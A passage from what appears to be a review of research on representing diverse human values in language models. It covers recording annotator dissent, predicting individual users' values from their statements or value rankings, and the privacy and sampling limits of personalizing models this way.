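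Xu and colleagues argue that disagreement among annotators is worth preserving for its own sake, even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. When only one decision is possible, they would have AI systems record the dissent alongside it, as courts do when judges disagree. A model giving advice could similarly recommend one course of action and explain why many people in the user's country would choose another, so that the user learns what others expect without having to accept it. Some limits would still be needed, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may rule out some viewpoints, such as hate speech. A government that enforces official values would set those limits very differently from a human rights group.

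### Modeling individuals instead of groups

Jiang and colleagues propose inferring each person's values from that person's own statements rather than grouping people, which they think invites stereotypes. This would avoid the choice between majority and minority.

The results only partly support this. On polar questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 54.8 percent with no information about the person and 60.6 percent with 50 of the person's own statements. Adding demographic facts to the statements did not significantly improve accuracy. But accuracy with 50 statements was hardly better than with demographic facts alone, and few users would answer 50 questions before asking for advice.

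A shorter questionnaire might be enough if it asked about the right things. Participants in Yao and colleagues' study ranked the values that mattered to them in a situation and then wrote the answer they considered right. A language model judged that 95.3 percent of the answers fit the rankings. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5 percent, so the order matters somewhat, though less than the choice of values. People from the same culture ranked values most similarly when the situations concerned the same topic. A few questions about family might therefore help a model give better advice on family matters, but not on politics.

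Rankings can also reveal differences between people who reach the same conclusion. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean cared most about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public order. They would probably disagree about a true report that caused a panic, and a model that had learned only their shared conclusion couldn't predict that disagreement.

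Users may not want a company to store their views on religion or sex, and in some countries a leak could put them in danger. A system that adapts to each user may also confirm what that user already believes.

Models that predict an individual's values still depend on who answers the surveys, because they learn from other respondents which values tend to go together. If hardly any of those respondents are Kenyan, a Kenyan who supplies 200 statements will still get predictions based mostly on how people elsewhere combine their views.
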